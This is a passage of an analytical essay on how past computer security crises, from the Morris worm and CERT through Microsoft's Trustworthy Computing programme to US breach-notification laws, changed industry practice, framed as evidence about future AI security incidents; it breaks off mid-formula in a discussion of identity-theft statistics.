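# How past technology security crises changed industry practice, and what they predict for AI

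## What counts as a security crisis and as lasting change

A security crisis in computing is an incident, or a series of incidents, that convinces people outside the security profession that current practice is failing. Since the late 1980s, such crises have included programs that spread unaided across the Internet, thefts of card numbers and customer records from large companies, and break-ins at firms whose software or digital signatures millions of people depend on. Some responses changed how the industry works for decades. Others shrank as soon as attention moved on, or a later government withdrew them.

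Since 2025, AI systems have begun to figure in security incidents. Past crises in ordinary software are the closest available evidence on whether such incidents will change what AI companies do.

### Flaws, fixes and the people who install them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something its owner did not permit, such as read a private file or run their own program. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A virus, in the narrow sense, needs a person to open or run something first, though officials and newspapers have often used "worm" and "virus" interchangeably. A breach happens when someone gains access to data or systems they have no right to. It may start from a vulnerability or from a stolen or guessed password.

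A patch protects a computer only after someone has written it and someone else has installed it, and publishing it reveals the flaw to attackers. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed a version of the Unix operating system, sent out a patch for a flaw in a program that transfers files between machines. In November and December intruders used the same flaw to enter Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress. Mitre had patched many of its computers, but not the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched the machines that ran Berkeley's software but was still waiting for the maker of its other machines to supply a fix.

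### Why software makers underinvested in security

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, argues that poor security has at least as much to do with incentives as with carelessness. Part of the trouble is that hardly any buyers can tell whether a program is secure, though anyone can tell whether it is fast or has the right features.

Anderson applied the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to software security. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Like the owner of a good car, a software firm that spends heavily on security cannot charge for the extra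 quality, because its customers have no way to check it.

Anderson also argued that security depends on who bears the loss. A computer user might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, he wrote, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from taking part in an attack on Amazon. His best evidence concerned cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible, and the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson gives no figures for this comparison, and the countries surely differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if liability makes banks more careful.

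Speed mattered as well. Many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, so the first to gain a large following tends to keep it. In such a market, Anderson held, it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also made life harder for the outside programmers whose applications a new operating system needed in order to win. (Open-source projects, which often have no revenue at all, face a starker version of the problem.)

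The delay came partly from the difficulty and cost of patching, not just from indifference. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that it sold three or four kinds of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single fix required about 12 different patches. The vendor had to test each one for new flaws, and sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

Even a vendor that wants to fix its product's flaws is unlikely to find the one an attacker will use. Anderson imagined a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, so testers find about one bug per thousand hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours finds thousands, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1 percent. (Anderson put it at 10 percent, but his own assumptions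 give 10 million divided by a billion, which strengthens his argument.) He acknowledged that some changes, such as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program), might remove a whole class of bugs at once. But finding and patching flaws one at a time, however diligently, leaves plenty for the next attacker, which is one reason crises in this field keep coming back.

### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

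On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. A graduate student, Robert Morris, had written it, and it became known as the Morris worm. The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had reached most of the major research centres in the United States.

The worm spread in four ways, according to GAO. It exploited a debugging feature of sendmail, a program that routes email, to send itself to distant machines and run there. It exploited a flaw in fingerd, a program that gives out public information about users. It guessed passwords. Once on a machine, it also used "trusted host" settings, which let colleagues move between neighbouring computers without typing a password. The worm kept copying itself until the machines slowed down, but it destroyed no files. Computer experts judged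 that a slightly altered version could have erased files, or changed them without anyone noticing for weeks.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated that the worm had reached 10 percent of its own computers. Others then applied that share to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and a cost between $100,000 and $10 million. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), an essay on AI governance from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, still states the 10 percent figure as fact. Damage estimates are often this uncertain, which is a good reason to define a crisis by whom it convinces instead of by the damage it does.

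University programmers did most of the repair work. They worked by telephone and fax because many sites had disconnected from the network, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Afterwards, managers from the major sites called for a central place where users could report problems. In mid-November DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had five core staff and more than 100 specialists on call, and it expected to need DARPA funding for three to five years.

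CERT is still operating 38 years later. On 16 November 2026 it published CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), a notice that an attacker could get past the file checks in several companies' programs by spelling a file name with alternative characters. From the start, CERT could make recommendations but could not compel anyone to follow them. GAO observed that it had "no authority". More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws it had used.

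GAO recommended a stronger measure, an interagency group to set security policy for the whole Internet, and asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to arrange it. The office did not intend to comply, and GAO closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented". GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) found that the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread by e-mail that year, affected most federal agencies, and that the government had again been ineffective at detecting the attack early and warning them.

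### What political scientists say a crisis can do

Within two weeks the worm had led to a small advisory team, but it never led to the stronger body. A standard explanation in political science for such a difference comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes who governs, what interest groups want, and how politicians read the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey research in this tradition, stress that the window is often fleeting. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises Kingdon's list of reasons it can close: the crisis passes, a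 key official leaves, people believe the problem has gone away, or no single proposal wins out.

The 1988 case fits reasonably well. A coordination centre was cheap, the people who had fought the worm were asking for one, and DARPA could pay for it out of its own funds. The interagency group needed several agencies to cooperate, and the White House office left any action dependent on a bill that Congress had not yet acted on. Still, the scheme is easier to apply after the event than before it, and it has not explained well why so many policies go unchanged for long periods. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this using Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. On their account, little changes until such an arrangement breaks down.

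Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for, among other things, a "crisis or disaster that comes along to call attention to the problem". Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) tightened this rather loose definition. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland's definition requires an event to be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm later, and the harm must fall on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. A fast worm easily meets these conditions, but an intrusion that stays hidden for months, and that officials hear of before anyone else, meets them less well.

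Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will have much effect. Many disasters produce only a burst of bad press. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open windows for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem did. School shootings in the United States get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many such laws merely send more money to existing programmes.

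Anthony Downs was gloomier. In 1972 the economist described an "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his example, in Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972). It has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public is not paying attention.
2. Dramatic events bring alarm, along with great confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
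4. Interest declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and others are simply bored.
5. The issue drifts into a long twilight, with occasional revivals.

The third stage of the cycle matters most. Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority and stem from something the majority, or a powerful minority, enjoys. Insecure software seems to fit this description fairly well, since breaches harm some people while nearly everyone likes cheap software that is released early.

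Downs still thought that public alarm could have lasting effects. He wrote that the institutions and programmes governments create at the peak of concern "almost always persist" and keep having some effect after the public has moved on. His own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, did not last. It was running the American anti-poverty programmes when he wrote, but a successor had replaced it by 1975, and Congress abolished the successor in 1981. The evidence supports him better on timing. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested his idea on US government organisations, found that their activity peaked at the height of public concern or just after it. If that holds for companies too, any change that will outlast a crisis has to be in place early, before the expense becomes clear.

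### A test for lasting change

A durable response is a change in practice that is still enforced, and still has consequences for those who evade it, five to ten years after the crisis. Survival alone is too weak a test. CERT has survived, but a vendor that ignored it in 1988 faced no penalty, so it counts as a lasting institution and not as a durable response. The definition includes a waiting period because promises are easiest to make in the months when everyone is watching. That period has not yet ended for crises after 2021, so any verdict on them is provisional.

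Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another.

1. Who could compel the change? Governments can, but so can a gatekeeper, a party able to cut a company off from its users or customers, such as a browser maker, a card network or a large buyer.
2. Did a remedy already exist? Kingdon's windows close quickly, and a fix that still needs inventing may miss them.
3. Who paid? If the party that could prevent the loss does not bear it, the cash-machine story suggests that effort will lapse. One remedy is a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of a loss to the party that failed to adopt a protection.
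4. How did anyone check compliance? Anderson described a security certification scheme, the Common Criteria, in which the vendor chose and paid the evaluator and so had every reason to look for a lenient one. In none of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on had the scheme proved satisfactory.
5. What remained after five years, and after ten?

The cases have to include weak responses and responses that were later reversed. Failures may have begun with the same frightening incidents and heavy press coverage as the famous successes, so only by including them can one tell which features made a difference. Looking at successes alone could wrongly suggest that fright and coverage are enough to bring reform. Birkland's book covers both failures and successes, across earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The temptation to skip failures is strong in writing about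 AI, where many people hope for a warning shot, an event that shows a larger future danger while doing limited harm itself. The essay from the GW Regulatory Studies Center draws its lesson for AI from the Morris worm and the founding of CERT, but leaves out the stronger body that GAO asked for and did not get.

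## The Windows worms of 2001 to 2003 and Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme

The Morris worm led to the creation of an advisory team with no power over software makers. Between 2001 and 2003, four more worms attacked Microsoft's products. Microsoft responded by stopping work on Windows to train its programmers, making security checks compulsory in software development, and releasing patches on a fixed monthly schedule. No law required these changes, and no single customer could cut Microsoft off from its market, so the case is a fair test of what commercial pressure can do by itself.

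### Four worms in twenty-five months

The Code Red worm attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's program for serving web pages. It exploited a buffer overflow, a common flaw in which a program copies more data into an area of memory than it can hold. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which an attacker can use to run their own instructions. The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch by 26 June. For *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the worm by recording the traffic that reached a large research network. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. On 19 July, a version that fixed this mistake infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

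The worm's built-in timer stopped it at midnight and was due to restart it on 1 August, which gave owners eleven days to patch their machines. Each day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the machines that had been infected to see whether they had been patched. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32 percent had been patched when the second outbreak began. The share then rose to 64 percent. The number of active infections climbed at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, which suggested that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. The parts of the Internet with the most machines infected at the same time belonged to Microsoft.

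Nimda followed on 18 September 2001. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver's *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) lists five ways it apparently spread. It attacked IIS directly, mailed itself to addresses it found, copied itself into shared folders, planted code on web pages to infect visitors, and entered through back doors left by other worms. At one California laboratory, connection attempts from infected machines rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

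Slammer began shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, through another buffer overflow, which Microsoft had patched six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes the worm's speed to its small size. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 probes a second in the early minutes. A typical copy of Code Red managed about 11, because it had to open a connection to each address and wait.

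The number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, the worm would take about 140 seconds, or slightly more than sixteen doublings, to spread from one machine to 75,000, the lowest estimate of how many it infected. By the same calculation, Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would take a little over eleven hours to reach 359,000 machines.

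The real outbreak was somewhat slower than this arithmetic suggests, because after about three minutes the worm's copies were competing for bandwidth. It still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators were blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Slammer destroyed no data, though its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures.

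Only a patch installed beforehand would have helped. David Litchfield, the researcher who had found the flaw, estimated that fewer than one in ten SQL Server installations had it. *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*, a history of the period by the journalist Lemos, quotes his estimate.

Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft had published a patch. It attacked a Windows service that lets one computer ask another to run a procedure. Ordinary desktop machines ran that service, so almost anyone with Windows 2000 or Windows XP was now a possible victim. In its first hours the worm doubled about every nine minutes. Estimates of how many computers it infected vary enormously. Monitoring of unused addresses detected about 106,000 sources on the busiest day, while Microsoft reported about 10 million infected PCs in the first few months and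 later more than 25 million. Microsoft's figures are running totals and the other covers a single day, but that difference is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Why Microsoft could not leave it to its customers

Patches for the flaws that Code Red, Slammer and Blaster exploited were available before the worms spread, and Microsoft said the same was true of Nimda. At first, the company blamed customers who had not installed the patches. After Nimda, a Microsoft spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* said that fully patched companies had not been harmed and that IIS was as secure as its competitors.

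Gartner, a firm that advises large companies on what technology to buy, drew the opposite conclusion. Its analyst John Pescatore argued that anyone hit by Nimda, so soon after all the publicity about Code Red, had proved unable to keep up with IIS. He compared the program to a Fiat, a car to buy only if you are prepared to have it repaired a lot. The Register (2001) reported on 24 September that Gartner wanted businesses hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS". (eWeek's version was harsher, and had Pescatore telling them to stop using it at once.)

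That summer, before Code Red, the insurer J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers had already begun charging clients who used IIS up to 15 percent more. It had surveyed more than 400 companies and found that administrators of Windows systems tended to be less well trained and to change jobs more often. Clients who could prove they kept up with patches got a discount. Other insurers did not copy the surcharge, and Gartner's advice probably mattered more because it reached the largest buyers.

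Anderson had argued that software firms neglect security because customers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. The worms gave customers a crude way to tell, because a company that had cleaned up after both Code Red and Nimda knew roughly what IIS was costing it, however little it knew about the code. Microsoft bore some of the cost too. Nimda was hard to remove, which lengthened support calls, and Microsoft bused engineers to its call centre to handle the volume, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*.

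It is less clear how many customers left IIS. In anniversary essays that Microsoft published in 2022, Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalled only that the worms had made some customers "rethink" using it. The company may have been more worried about future sales than hurt by present losses. It was about to sell businesses .NET, a new range of Internet services and programming tools that depended on customers trusting Microsoft with their data. Techpartner.news' *Ballmer launches security Blitzkrieg* reported that by October 2003 the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, was telling business partners that the security crisis threatened Microsoft as much as the antitrust case that had nearly split it in two.

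### What Microsoft had ready before the memo

Several of Microsoft's remedies predated the memo that Bill Gates, its chairman, sent to all employees in January 2002, where popular accounts usually begin. BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) is by a former employee who joined Microsoft's security response centre in April 2001, although Lemos writes that the company had no such centre that year. A small team called the Secure Windows Initiative was already helping product groups find flaws. According to Microsoft's *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*, engineers first used PREfix, a tool that scans source code for likely errors, on Windows 2000.

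Howard, who belonged to that team, recalled that it worked well with individual groups but could not reach enough of them, and that its members kept answering the same questions. So he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, and drew on Code Red and Nimda as they finished it. In October 2001 the .NET security group showed Howard some flaws it had found. The flaws were serious enough for the group to stop development, train everyone and look for more. The Windows division later paused its own development in a similar way, on a much larger scale.

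The book came out in December. Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy. The following Monday, Gates wrote to say he had read it and loved it. Meanwhile, another executive, Craig Mundie, was preparing the wider programme that became Trustworthy Computing. In Kingdon's terms, the worms were the problem, Gates provided the political will, and people inside the company had already spent at least a year working on the solution. If they had started in September 2001, they could hardly have begun retraining the Windows division four months later.

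### From a memo to a compulsory process

Gates sent the memo on 15 January 2002. He called Trustworthy Computing the company's highest priority and asked for computing as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. When staff had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the full text in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Its reporter was unimpressed that Gates held up recent changes to the Outlook e-mail program as a model, because Microsoft had made them only after years of public humiliation. In Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), the security experts Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack proposed judging the company by what it did.

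The scepticism was reasonable. Cherry (2002), an independent analyst who followed Microsoft, counted Trustworthy Computing as the company's third security initiative in a year in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*. Cherry still gave it better odds than the other two, partly because it came from the top executive.

The first result was an expensive and easily verified halt to Windows development, which Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described later that year in an interview carried by DevX. The company trained about 8,500 people in late January. From 1 February it stopped all other work on Windows while teams drew up threat models, then reviewed code and tested it. The halt lasted nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, as Abreu reported in *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (2002). Microsoft had made its money by shipping features,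 so stopping feature work for two months was a more convincing signal than the memo.

The halt was a one-time measure, however, and programmers kept writing new code. Microsoft's longer-lasting answer was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of compulsory steps launched in July 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it worked. At the planning stage, each product team got an adviser from a central security team. During design, the product team wrote a threat model that listed what the software had to protect and how an attacker might reach it, estimated the risks, and chose a countermeasure for each. The team also had to switch off by default any feature that most users would not need. Code Red had shown the danger of leaving such features on when it infected desktops running web servers that their users had never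 asked for.

While writing the code, programmers followed standards that ruled out error-prone ways of handling text and memory, and ran scanning tools such as PREfix. Testers used "fuzzing", feeding a program malformed input to see whether it failed. People then read the riskiest code themselves, since the tools missed things. Once the product was complete, the team held a further "security push" that also covered old code carried over from earlier versions. Lipner and Howard rated threat modelling as the most valuable step. They considered it much less valuable to hire experts to attack the finished product, and believed that if an attack found many flaws, the earlier steps had failed.

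The Final Security Review took place two to six months before a product was completed. The central team, which did not answer to the product's developers, questioned them, reopened bugs they had dismissed as harmless, and checked the product against attacks that had recently worked on similar software. Every product covered by the SDL had to go through this review before release. It is less certain that the reviewers could stop a release, because Lipner and Howard describe the review as "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and say it gave senior managers a picture of the remaining risk. The reviewers were Microsoft employees, which avoided the fault Anderson had found in the Common Criteria, where vendors shopped around for a lenient evaluator, but meant that customers had to take the company's word for the outcome.

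The rules covered any software that handled personal data, connected to a network, or was meant for use in organisations. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports Howard's estimate that such software made up about 90 percent of what Microsoft shipped. Engineers on these products had to take security training every year, and the company tracked attendance up to vice-president level.

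Better code in future products would not protect the machines already in use, and Blaster had shown how many of those there were. On 9 October 2003 Ballmer announced two changes to address this. One was to release patches monthly, except in emergencies, because customers had complained of having to drop everything at unpredictable moments, according to InternetNews' *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*. A fixed date lets a company plan testing and installation.

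The second change was Service Pack 2, an update for Windows XP with protections that Microsoft (2003) said were meant to work even where users had not installed patches. The most important was a firewall, a filter that refuses unrequested connections from outside. Windows XP already had one, but users had to turn it on until Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, did so for them. A worm like Blaster has to reach a service that accepts outside connections, and a firewall blocks it even if the computer's owner doesn't know about the flaw. Redmond Channel Partner's *Ballmer Speech Short on New Approaches* (2003) nonetheless found little new in the speech beyond the monthly patches.

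### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft's main evidence that the programme worked was a comparison of security bulletins, the notices it issues when it patches a flaw. Lipner and Howard compared products before and after they went through parts of the new process. The counts below come from Microsoft's 2004 summary of a progress report by Gates.

| Products compared | Earlier version | Later version | Period |
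|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 (critical or important bulletins only) | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 15 months each |
| Exchange 2000 (e-mail server), before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 months each |

A fall from 40 to 9 is large, and comparing each product at the same age was sensible because outsiders find many flaws soon after a release. Raw yearly totals would have been much less useful. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), Microsoft issued 100 bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002. The total therefore fell before the memo and rose in the year of the security push.

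Even matched counts have weaknesses. Microsoft decided what to publish and how severe to rate it, and it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retroactively because it had no formal rating system when that product came out. A bulletin can also cover several flaws, so the number of bulletins can fall even if the number of flaws does not. The monthly schedule, which began halfway through the 320 days for Windows Server 2003, may have encouraged Microsoft to combine flaws in this way. Other Microsoft counts showed smaller improvements. Naraine reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, without stating the period, and Howard told an interviewer for Microsoft that critical or important vulnerabilities had fallen by 63 percent in the first year.

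The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons are even weaker. Each follows one product over time, and outsiders might have reported fewer flaws in the later months anyway because they had already found the easy ones. All three comparisons also depend on how hard outsiders were looking for flaws. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but thought it premature to claim that the process improved security.

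Tests by outsiders give some support. Dan Kaminsky, an independent security researcher, ran fuzzing tests on successive versions of Microsoft Office. Lipner, quoted in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, said Kaminsky found 126 exploitable flaws in the 2003 version and 7 potential ones in the 2010 version. Because an outsider chose the method and applied it to both versions, this comparison avoids most of the problems with bulletins, although fuzzing finds only some kinds of flaw. Litchfield, who discovered the flaw that Slammer exploited, wrote that more than three years passed before anyone found a major flaw in SQL Server 2005.

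The web server IIS offers perhaps the strongest evidence, because attackers had strong reasons to keep attacking it. In the two years after Microsoft released version 6, it issued one security bulletin for the server, for a flaw in a component that the standard installation did not include.

These figures don't measure harm to users, most of whom were running older versions. Blaster spread during the same period in which Windows Server 2003 earned its good record. Two years after the outbreak, Microsoft's removal tool was still finding the worm on hundreds of machines a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. A researcher quoted in the article attributed this mainly to home users who were still running the original Windows XP and had never installed an update.

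### Whether repetition mattered more than the first shock

Slammer struck days after Microsoft marked the memo's first anniversary with a speech and a letter to customers. In *Slammer Worm*, Cherry (2003) thought the worm would make the SQL Server group take security seriously, as Code Red had done with the Windows group. If so, he wrote, customers had to worry that each product group would need its own crisis first.

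A good deal of evidence supports him. Lemos writes that after Slammer, the SQL Server team stopped work on its next version and reviewed the old code as well. After Blaster, Microsoft took programmers off their normal work and trained them to answer customers' calls. Tim Rains, who had joined the incident response group two days before Slammer, said that Slammer had made the company more serious but that Blaster "really galvanized the entire company". The monthly patches and the new plan for Service Pack 2 came two months after Blaster, and the compulsory SDL came within a year.

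Practice also improved Microsoft's emergency response. In *Sasser Worm Anniversary & MSRC Learnings* (2005), a member of the response team wrote that Slammer had prompted the company's incident plan, which was only partly in place when Blaster arrived. Recovery from Blaster took 38 days. After months of reviews and drills, recovery from Sasser, a similar worm of April 2004, took five days. The worms were not identical and Microsoft does not define recovery, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but it is plausible that the response became faster.

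Similarly, customers sharply increased their patching against Code Red only after the second outbreak, which fits the research on repeated events that DeLeo and colleagues cite.

The case for the first shock's importance is that it led to the expensive decisions. Gates wrote the memo, and Microsoft halted Windows development, a year before Slammer. The final review dates from late 2002 and early 2003, and Windows Server 2003, the product with the best figures, went on sale in April 2003, before Blaster. The SQL Server group had also held a security push before releasing Service Pack 3, which the dates of the bulletin counts place no later than about January 2003. Slammer spread because customers had not installed a patch, and more care over new code could not have prevented that.

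The "first shock" was a pair of worms two months apart, and Gartner's advice applied only to companies hit by both. One worm might have been dismissed as bad luck. Code Red and Nimda exposed careless code and needless features, Slammer exposed administrators' failure to install patches, and Blaster exposed home computers that nobody administered. Each time, Microsoft added a remedy for the newest failure. A series of identical worms would probably have taught the company less, and a single worm would have left it with better code for new products and little protection for old ones. The order of events suggests, but cannot prove, that the first pair started the programme and the second pair kept it from narrowing to a single product or lapsing after its first year. By Downs's account of public attention, such an expensive programme should have been in danger by then.

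### Spread to other companies and the end of the group

Microsoft published the SDL in 2007 and later released some of its tools for free. Lemos names Apple, Adobe, Oracle and Google among the firms that followed Microsoft, though he does not say what each adopted. Smaller firms seem to have been slow to adopt it. After the release of Windows Vista, Datamation described the group interested in it outside Microsoft as fairly small but growing. Marc Maiffret of eEye told Lemos that technology companies improve security only "when they have enough black eyes", and other firms had not been through the same worms and had no obligation to copy the process.

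The Microsoft security measures that spread most easily were those that required the least work from other programmers. Code Red and Nimda had prompted Microsoft's compiler team to add automatic defences against buffer overflows. Later versions of Windows randomised the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker could not predict where anything was. Outside developers could get such protections by setting a few compiler options. Anderson had made an exception in his otherwise pessimistic calculation for changes like these, which deal with a whole class of bugs at once.

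In September 2014, during a large round of layoffs, Microsoft dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a separate group and moved some of its staff to the cloud services division and others to the legal department. The SDL, which the group had created, continued. In the 2022 essays, Mark Cartwright, a Microsoft manager, wrote that the whole company still used a single SDL process, which by then also covered cloud services, open-source code and machine learning. Judging by his account, the SDL was a durable response within Microsoft, still in use eighteen years after its launch. It was good advice for other companies too, but they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

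James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has spent his career looking for flaws in Windows, wrote in the same collection that exploitable bugs had become harder to find, but there were more places to look. Many of the new places were in the cloud, where Microsoft runs the software itself and security depends on how staff handle keys and accounts as well as how they write code. In 2023, after intruders had broken into its cloud e-mail service, Microsoft started an equally broad programme, the Secure Future Initiative.

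## Card and personal-data breaches: disclosure laws, card-industry rules and chip cards

Theft of personal data is harder to notice than a Windows worm, which administrators usually detected quickly because it slowed the company's network to a crawl. A company can lose millions of records without the people named in them noticing until a stranger borrows money in their name, and even then they can seldom tell which company lost the data. Companies therefore had little reason to spend money on preventing these thefts and some reason to keep quiet about them. US state legislatures responded by requiring companies to notify the people affected. The card networks wrote a security standard for every business that handles card numbers, and later pushed banks and shops to adopt cards that are hard to copy.

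### California's law and the ChoicePoint letters

In 2002, intruders got into the California state payroll database, which held financial details of thousands of employees, including state legislators. Nobody told them for several weeks, according to the law firm Littler. A bill on notification was already before the legislature, and *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) recounts that it then passed quickly, with no votes against. One of its sponsors, Joe Simitian, did not think the process had been orderly. He credited "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents, in a passage quoted by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

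California's breach-notification law, *SB 1386*, took effect on 1 July 2003. It required any business operating in California to notify state residents if an unauthorised person had obtained their unencrypted personal information. Customers could sue a company that failed to do so. A company that encrypted its records did not have to notify anyone, which gave it a reason to encrypt.

For a year and a half the law attracted little attention outside the state. That changed with the breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta that sold personal records to more than 50,000 businesses. Criminals had signed up as customers, without breaking into its computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, later alleged that the warning signs had been obvious. It said applicants had given commercial mail drops as their business addresses and used public fax machines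 to apply on behalf of supposedly separate companies.

ChoicePoint learned of the fraud in October 2004, but Californians did not receive letters about it until the following February, according to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint to Disclose Fraud*. At first the company wrote only to the 35,000 Californians among the about 145,000 people affected, a total that later rose to 163,000. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) reports that the company agreed to notify the others after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it to. The head of California's privacy office told Pew that nobody would have known without the state's disclosure law.

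A law passed after a smaller, more local breach turned a fraud that ChoicePoint might have kept private into a national crisis, reversing the usual order in which a crisis produces a law. Under Birkland's definition of a focusing event, the public and policymakers must learn of the harm at virtually the same time, and they did so because of the notification letters.

Other states could copy California's law. By May 2005 six had passed laws, and Washington's followed California's closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005). The law in Georgia, where ChoicePoint was based, covered only data brokers. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) counts 22 states for the whole of 2005. By the end of 2009, 45 states had laws in force, and the last two, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018, according to Inside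 Privacy's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Opposition may have weakened as the laws spread. The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives, not where the company is based, so a national company that already had to notify Californians saved little by not notifying customers elsewhere.

ChoicePoint paid $10 million, then the largest civil penalty in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. It also had to hire an outside auditor every other year until 2026. In 2009 the FTC brought a second case, after the company left a monitoring tool switched off for four months and another breach followed.

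### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

A breach-notification law can help people protect themselves, for example by closing an account, and can push companies to improve their security to avoid having to send notices. Counting breaches before and after such a law is a poor test of either effect, because many breaches become public only once the law exists.

Romanosky and colleagues counted victims instead. They obtained the identity theft complaints that people in each state had made to the FTC, in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations. States had adopted their laws at different times, so a state without a law could serve as a comparison for one that had just passed its own. In simplified form, they estimated:

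log(complaints) = state effect + period effect + *b* × law + other factors

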